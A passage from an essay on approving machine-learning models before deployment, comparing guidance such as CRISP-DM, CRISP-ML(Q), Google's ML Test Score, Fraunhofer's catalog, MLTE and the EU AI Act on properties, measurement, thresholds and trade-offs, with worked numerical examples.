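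Agreement between people is a sensible basis for the threshold, but the result depends on how it is measured. The Incubator for AI reported that its tool had a higher F1 against a reviewer (0.816) than two reviewers had against each other (0.710). However, the reviewers had started from the tool's labels, which partly explains the tool's advantage. Suppose the tool assigns themes A and B, one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Each reviewer's F1 with the tool is 0.80, but their F1 with each other is only 0.67, because each differs from the tool by one theme and from the other reviewer by two.

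Experts should label the proposals without seeing the model's answers, as they did in Brazil's audit. The Department for Transport's tool scored 0.75 against labels that people had produced independently and 0.93 when researchers corrected the tool's own labels. The two tests used different questions, so the labelling method may not explain the whole gap.

For the Brazilian classifier, two experts could have independently labeled 400 new proposals. The rule could have been that the model's rate of agreement with each expert must be, for example, no more than five percentage points below the experts' rate of agreement with each other. If the model agreed with an expert on 70% of the proposals, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 4.5 points either way. The approver would have to decide whether that was precise enough.

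Such a sample would be almost useless for checking the rarest themes, because a theme with eight examples among 8,150 would be expected to appear only 0.4 times in 400 proposals. The team considered merging rare themes, but the analysts wanted the detail. An approver could have let the team keep the rare themes separate on condition that a person checked every proposal the model assigned to one, although this wouldn't catch rare-theme proposals that the model put elsewhere.

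The test also has to cover the complete system. At one point the developers split the work between one model for common themes and another for rare ones. Tested separately, the two models had accuracies of 77% and 75%. When the system had to choose which model to use for each proposal, accuracy fell to 53%, because the first model was overconfident and classified proposals that should have gone to the second.

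Some requirements didn't depend on the model. Before development started, an approver could have asked which servers would run it, who would grant access to the database, and which managers would try the labels in their work. They could also have asked for separate results for short and long proposals, or for formal and colloquial ones, which the team could calculate without knowing anything about the writers. Brazil had no general federal policy that required such questions. According to Queiroz (2026), in *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA*, the government was still preparing one in November 2026, when it had more than 300 AI systems running and another 600 in development.

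## What published guidance tells an approver, and what it leaves out

The Brazilian classifier had no agreed threshold, although its developers could have consulted many published guides to model evaluation. An approver needs a guide that helps determine which properties to check, how to measure them, where to set the thresholds, and who decides when requirements conflict. Six general documents published from 2000 to 2026 contain a lot of guidance on properties, a fair amount on measurement, and very little on thresholds and conflicts.

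### Success criteria in CRISP-DM and CRISP-ML(Q)

CRISP-DM, the "cross-industry standard process for data mining", dates from 2000 and divides a project into six phases, from understanding the business to deployment. In the fifth, evaluation, the original guide has the team compare its results with the success criteria the business set at the start, look for anything it overlooked, and decide whether to deploy the model, keep working or start a new project. The guide leaves the criteria to each project, so a team that sets only an accuracy target can follow every step and approve a model on accuracy alone.

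Teams still use CRISP-DM. *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects* (2026) follows it to find out which machine settings and maintenance work lead to defective castings in a foundry. The project's evaluation phase consists of measuring the model's performance with metrics suited to the foundry. That may be all this project needed, but a model used to refuse loans could go through the same phase without anyone testing it for fairness.

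*Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) criticizes CRISP-DM for giving no guidance on quality assurance and for ending at deployment, although a model can get worse as its surroundings change. CRISP-ML(Q) adds checks to every phase and a final phase for monitoring. It also requires success criteria at three levels. In the paper's example, a factory whose current manual process has a 3% failure rate wants a model to inspect its products. The business criterion is a failure rate below 3%, the machine-learning criterion is an accuracy above 97%, and the economic criterion is the cost saved per part.

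The existing process is a practical baseline for setting a threshold, but converting 3% failures into 97% accuracy is risky. Suppose 200 of 10,000 parts are defective, a missed defect costs €50, and throwing away a good part costs €2.

| | Program that passes every part | Model that finds most defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 0 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Good parts thrown away | 0 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 95.8% |
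| Cost of errors | €10,000 | €1,800 |

Only the useless program meets the accuracy criterion. Studer and colleagues do say that the three criteria must be consistent with each other, and that developers might later improve the share of defects found. An approver should treat consistency as essential and check the accuracy threshold against the costs before anyone trains a model.

CRISP-ML(Q) also has a rule for conflicts between requirements. Developers try to do as well as possible on the success criteria without violating the other requirements, such as robustness, explainability and limits on computing resources. They therefore choose a less accurate model that stays within the limits over a more accurate one that doesn't. At the end of the evaluation phase, experts in the subject and in machine learning decide whether to deploy the model. The rule doesn't help these experts set the limits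 or decide what to do if no model meets them all. The process isn't designed for safety-critical systems and doesn't cover legal questions.

One of the more useful decisions in the guidance comes long before the model is finished. If a feasibility check shows that there is too little data, the organization should stop the project or put it on hold. An approver who waits for a finished model misses this chance to reject the project before people do the work of building one.

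### Google's 28 tests

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists 28 tests based on Google's experience with live systems, seven each for the data, the model, the software around it, and the monitoring. Developers should check, for example, that a much simpler model wouldn't do just as well, that training twice on the same data produces the same model, and that staff can quickly go back to the previous version.

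One test requires good enough results on every important *slice* of the data, such as the users in one country, because overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy in one country falls by half. Breck and colleagues give two example limits for a slice: an error below 5%, and a change of less than 1% from the previous release. A team needs both limits. If the error in one country starts at 3% and rises by 0.4 percentage points with each release, every release passes the comparison with the previous one, but the fifth reaches 5% and fails the absolute limit.

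These numbers are illustrative and given without a sample size. A model that makes 6 errors on 200 examples has a measured error rate of 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the true error rate could be above the limit.

A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so excellent data tests can't make up for missing monitoring. But the score measures the testing rather than the model. A team that automated the slice test with a limit of 50% would earn the same point as one with a limit of 5%.

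The rubric also calls for software that approves or blocks each new model before it serves users. This makes sense for a model that is retrained every night, since a committee couldn't meet that often. Somebody still has to set the software's limits, and that choice deserves as much scrutiny as the approval of a single model.

### Fraunhofer's catalog

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a much longer catalog for developers and outside assessors. Most of its writers work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany. The catalog covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

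An assessor starts by rating the damage that a failure in each dimension could cause as low, medium or high, and can skip any dimension rated low. Reliability can never be rated low, because if wrong outputs did no damage, a random-number generator could replace the model. For fairness, the catalog rates automated lending high and includes personalized advertising among its examples of a low rating. The rating for advertising seems too low, because the catalog's own conditions for "low" include having no effect on people's options, and advertisements for jobs or loans can affect which opportunities people hear about.

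For each remaining dimension, the developers first identify the risks and then gather evidence on how they addressed them. The lender with a required selection ratio of 0.80 would first identify the groups that its model might disadvantage and explain which differences in treatment are justified. It would then choose the selection ratio as a metric, set a "target interval" of 0.80 or more, and justify both choices for this use. It would also document the test and the measures it took to reduce the gap between groups. The assessor judges whether all this is plausible, complete and appropriate. An assessor who runs new tests instead of relying on the developers' results can give stronger assurance.

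Poretschkin and colleagues left general thresholds out of the catalog because they want it to work for every kind of AI application, and a minimum that suits one application would be too low or too strict for another. They compare two kinds of handwriting recognition software. A mistake is a nuisance when the software suggests how to complete a handwritten word, but it could validate a forgery when the software checks signatures on contracts.

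A model can miss a criterion and still pass the assessment. At the end, the assessor looks at all six dimensions together, because improving one can harm another. For example, explaining a model in more detail may help attackers. A shortfall can be acceptable if it stays within reasonable limits and the developers can plausibly show that a trade-off makes it unavoidable.

This is more than most guidance offers on conflicts, but it doesn't specify how many extra mistakes are too many. The developers of the lender's model A could hardly call its low selection ratio unavoidable, because model B avoids it. They could reply that model B does so only by making 20 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. Until someone sets a limit, both sides can cite the rule.

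### Two negotiations in MLTE

Developers sometimes deliver an accurate model that is too slow for the product because nobody told them how fast it had to be. MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt") is meant to prevent this through scheduled meetings and a free software library. Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues describe it in *MLTEing Models* (2023). They developed it at the US Army, Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center.

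The process has five steps. Here is how they might go for an insurance company that wants a model to send customers' emails to the right department:

1. The developers and the model's future users agree on an accuracy metric and a goal. The company's present keyword rules get 84% right, so they settle on 90%.
2. The developers test and revise the model until it passes the agreed level. The fourth version gets 91% right.
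3. The developers meet the users and the system's owners again to agree on requirements beyond accuracy, and list them in a *specification*. Each answer must take at most 0.2 seconds on the company's existing servers, and spelling mistakes may lower accuracy by at most 3 points.
4. The developers run a *measurement* for each requirement. A *validator*, which is a small piece of code, compares the result with the acceptable values. The model takes 0.31 seconds and loses 2 points, so it fails on time and passes on robustness.
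5. The software combines the specification and the results in a report.

The second meeting is the most valuable part. By then the developers know roughly what the model can do, and the system's owners have to state limits they might otherwise not mention until the model is delivered. In Brazil, such a meeting could have revealed that the production servers had no graphics processors.

An approver who reads the insurer's report can see what time limit people agreed on and that the model is too slow to meet it. MLTE doesn't determine what happens next. The company could buy faster servers, accept slower answers, or use a smaller model and lose some accuracy. The participants have to negotiate again, and the process doesn't stop the most senior of them from changing the limit to 0.35 seconds. Maffey and colleagues hadn't yet tested the process with practitioners when they published it.

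### Thirty properties in seven categories

People can negotiate only about properties they think of, so MLTE's developers wanted a good list of them. An obvious source was ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 international standard that defines quality characteristics for AI systems. Lewis and colleagues object that it mixes properties of the model with properties of the whole system. Their example is "co-existence", which also appears in the general software standard ISO/IEC 25010 and means a product's ability to share its environment with other products without harming them. A developer who has only the model can't test this. The developer can test the model's memory use, but someone who knows the system has to supply the limit.

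Their February 2026 quality model contains only properties that developers can test on a *machine-learning component*, meaning the model and the code that prepares its inputs and, where necessary, converts its outputs. The researchers began with 163 properties, which they copied from three international standards and two earlier studies, one of them from Booking.com. They put each on a card and merged duplicates until they had 80 groups. Then they sorted the groups by where a tester could check them:

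- 44 groups were testable on the component.
- 65 were properties of the whole system that place requirements on the component.
- 10 were testable only on the whole system.

A group could have more than one label. For example, fairness and response time can be tested on the component but also depend on what the system needs. The researchers kept the 44 component-level groups and condensed them into 35 definitions. They removed "trustworthiness" because it combines several other properties, and after more rounds of discussion they settled on 30 definitions.

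| Category | Properties |
|---|---|
| Behavior analysis | Analyzability, monitorability, testability, understandability |
| Confidence | Explainability, functional correctness, interpretability |
| Consistency | Repeatability, reproducibility |
| Continued operation | Deployability, resilience, reliability, resource utilization, robustness, time behavior |
| Maintenance and evolution | Domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability |
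| Responsible AI | Compliance, economic risk, fairness, health and safety risk, inclusivity, societal and ethical risk |
| Security and privacy | Privacy, resistance to malicious use |

Some of these names are similar but lead to different tests. *Repeatability* means the same component gives equivalent results for equivalent inputs. *Reproducibility* means retraining on similar data produces a model that works the same way. A document-reading tool could be repeatable yet give noticeably different answers after every retraining.

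The sorting required judgment. The researchers' initial agreement on the labels was moderate, about 0.54 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they settled their differences by discussion. Another team might produce a different list. The researchers left out scalability, for example, because they consider it a property of the system, although it was among the ten properties practitioners mentioned most.

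The criticism of ISO/IEC 25059 is convincing for a developer or an outside supplier, who needs a list of things to test before handing the model over, but less convincing for an approver, who has to judge the whole system anyway. The Brazilian team's two models did much worse together than separately, and no list of component properties would have revealed that. The new quality model is also slightly inconsistent with its own principle. One of its 30 properties is the ability to reduce the risk that the component's results pose to society, which seems hard to test without knowing what the system does with the results.

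### Four questions, six answers

| | Which properties? | How to measure them? | Which thresholds? | Who settles conflicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP-DM | The project's own success criteria | Left to the project | Left to the project | The project team decides what to do next |
| CRISP-ML(Q) | Success at three levels, robustness, explainability, resource use | Suggested methods in each phase | Derived from the business goal, with one worked example | Other requirements limit the search for better scores, and experts decide on deployment |
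| ML Test Score | 28 tests | Short instructions for each test | Example limits of 5% and 1% | Software can veto a model, but no rule says who sets its limits |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality characteristics of AI systems | Definitions of each characteristic | None | No rule |
| Fraunhofer catalog | Six dimensions, divided into risk areas | Accepted metrics and types of evidence | Developers set and justify them | An assessor weighs the dimensions together |
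| MLTE | 30 properties | At least one example test for each | Participants negotiate them | Participants negotiate, with no rule for a deadlock |

More specialized guidance has similar gaps. The US bank regulators' SR 26-2 leaves each bank to set its own performance thresholds. AMLAS, the method behind the pedestrian detector's safety case, assumes somebody has already worked out the right safety requirements.

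Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier quality models in *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* and found broad agreement on which aspects to measure. They also found that the models were often too abstract to help practitioners, and that there was too little research on how the properties affect each other or whether a system can satisfy them all. They then wrote a concrete quality model for software that sorts purchase requests at Fujitsu. It includes metrics for properties as different as missing data, storage space and energy use, but no method for combining the results into the overall judgment an approver has to make.

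### What practitioners know and use

*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 interview and survey studies with more than 4,758 participants in total. In nine of the studies, practitioners reported having no standard process or guidelines for assessing qualities such as fairness, security and safety. Some waited for customers to complain before looking into fairness. In 19 studies, practitioners found it difficult to test models without a specification, and a problem in many of those studies was deciding how many and what kinds of mistakes are acceptable.

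These figures count studies rather than people, and many of the studies were designed to find problems, so they can't show how many teams manage well. They also come from 2022 or earlier, before teams could have used MLTE. Still, the complaint that there are no guidelines on fairness or security conflicts with the number of documents on those subjects. One explanation is that the documents don't reach the people who build models.

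Habibullah and Horkoff (2021), in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, interviewed ten practitioners about non-functional requirements such as safety, fairness and speed. Some didn't know the term until the researchers showed them a list, and the list may have influenced their answers. Eight defined these requirements for the model, but only four defined them for the whole system and two for the data. The practitioners complained of missing baselines, poor documentation and not knowing how to measure what they wanted. A safety expert in the car industry, whose team tested its systems and then judged whether they were safe, was "not aware of any possible measure yet" for machine learning.

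The survey of 22 practitioners by Lewis and colleagues gives a similar impression. The practitioners' lists of tests focused heavily on accuracy, and more than half of them had done no more than read about quality attributes. Of the 30 properties, they rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important. Explainability was in the bottom five, and opinions on fairness varied.

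The participants also rated response time as one of the five easiest properties to test, although they had mentioned it far less often than accuracy in their own lists. Difficulty therefore probably isn't the main reason teams neglect it. More likely, nobody has told them the limit, which fits the researchers' view. All 22 participants agreed that considering such properties helps find problems early, but this is weak support for the quality model because the researchers had invited them and worded the statement favorably.

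Research on deployment also gives this part of the work little space. In *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022) reviewed published reports from many industries and divided the problems among four stages. Verification, where a team checks a model against its requirements, has a short section and accounts for 6 of the 31 issues they assign to these stages. They leave out the formulation of requirements because they don't consider it a problem specific to machine learning. That is reasonable for a survey, but it excludes the step in which somebody would set a threshold.

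The section is short, but it includes a good warning about test conditions. A team prepared machine-learning software to control a radio on the International Space Station and tested it extensively in an emulated environment on the ground. Conditions on the station were so harsh that the team could carry out only some of its planned experiments. Paleyes and colleagues also observe that mathematical proofs of a model's correctness are rare in practice, and that regulations more often define what counts as good enough. They give the example of banking, which has official rules on how to build, approve and maintain models.

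Records of actual approvals are even harder to find than case studies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* reports interviews with six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, most of whom could point only to internal frameworks or standards, or to tools that support them. In two pilot assessments, the researchers didn't collect the systems' data or performance results themselves, and the paper notes that outsiders often have trouble getting access to such material.

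### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices compulsory for *high-risk* uses, such as credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about public benefits. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may mean having a backup. If it keeps learning after release, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs become new training data. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so a buyer such as a hospital or employer can at least compare them with its own needs.

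Article 9 goes further on thresholds than most voluntary guidance. Before release, providers must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act doesn't supply the numbers, so providers must set them before testing. A high-risk project that never agreed on a threshold would have difficulty showing that it complied, however well its model worked. Article 9 refers only to "an appropriate balance" for handling conflicts between requirements.

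As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act was to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, partly because the European standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline for the supporting standards. A provider should check the current consolidated text before relying on either set of dates.

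The standards matter because of their legal effect. Once the EU officially lists a European standard, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. Following an international standard such as ISO/IEC 25059 doesn't have this effect by itself. A European standard could supply test methods and reporting rules, but it would face the same difficulty as Fraunhofer's catalog if it set one accuracy threshold for every high-risk system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* cites a study in which auditing practice was converging on the Act and a voluntary US framework, both of which the paper describes as still quite broad.

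### Whether guidance could offer more than lists

Published guidance gives an approver dozens of properties to choose from, with definitions and often example tests. It offers little on thresholds or trade-offs. Poretschkin and colleagues give the usual justification, that thresholds depend on the application and nobody can set them in general.

This reply is correct but incomplete. If a standard set a general minimum accuracy, many teams would probably copy it, as the pedestrian detector's developers did with an example from published guidance. Some would stop improving their model once they reached it.

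But a threshold that depends on context can still follow from a general method. Suppose that each flag from a model costs $c$ to check, and that a correct flag saves $b$. Checking the flags pays for itself only if

$$\text{precision} > \frac{c}{b}.$$

If checking a part costs €5 and finding a defect saves €50, at least 10% of the model's flags must be right for the checks to break even. For an aircraft part, where finding a defect might save €5,000, 0.1% is enough. This calculation ignores the defects that the model misses, and it works only when people can agree on the costs. A wrongful welfare investigation does harm beyond wasting an official's time, and a formula can't determine how much weight to give that harm. But to use the formula, an approver has to write down a value, which others can then dispute.

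General rules are also possible for the amount of evidence. If a model makes no errors in a test, the team needs about 60 examples to show with the usual 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, about 300 for a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. These numbers are the same in a bank and a hospital, provided the examples are independent and resemble the real cases. Guidance could also set a default burden of proof, for instance that the whole confidence interval must meet the threshold whenever a mistake could cause serious harm.

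Guidance could require an organization to state, before the final test, how much of one measure it will give up to improve another. The lender might accept losing up to 25 correct decisions per 1,000 applicants to raise the selection ratio to 0.80. Model B would then be acceptable on its measured figures, and "unavoidable" would have a definite meaning. The lender would choose the limit, but the guidance would require a named person to approve it and a written reason for any later change. Upstart and its monitor had no such agreement when they began their long argument about acceptable losses of accuracy.

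Where quality can't be measured in numbers, guidance can describe levels of it in words. The maturity matrix in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes levels from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading" for each stage of a project, and grades the process and the outcome separately. On whether a system suits the organization, a team gets the lowest process grade if it never considered how people do the task today. One pilot assessment covered a tool for tagging business documents that the company never deployed. A designer described the work as "building something that no one was asking for". An assessor could have found this problem before the model was built.

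Published approval records would probably help most. Each record would state the intended use, each threshold and the reason for it, the test results, who made the decision and on what conditions, and how the model performed a year later. With 50 records for hospital alarms, an approver could see that most hospitals accept perhaps three to nine false alarms for each real one, and would have to explain a limit of 30. The results after a year would also show which thresholds had been too lenient, which a list of properties cannot show.

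Publishing these records would reveal some details that help attackers or competitors, and an approver could copy a number from a record as thoughtlessly as from a standard. A company could withhold the details of its security tests, and the recorded reasons and later results would make careless copying easier to spot. A harder problem is that companies may have little reason to publish voluntarily. One expert interviewed about third-party assurance couldn't imagine any organization they had worked for submitting to it. A large buyer, such as a hospital group or a government department, could require a published record before buying.
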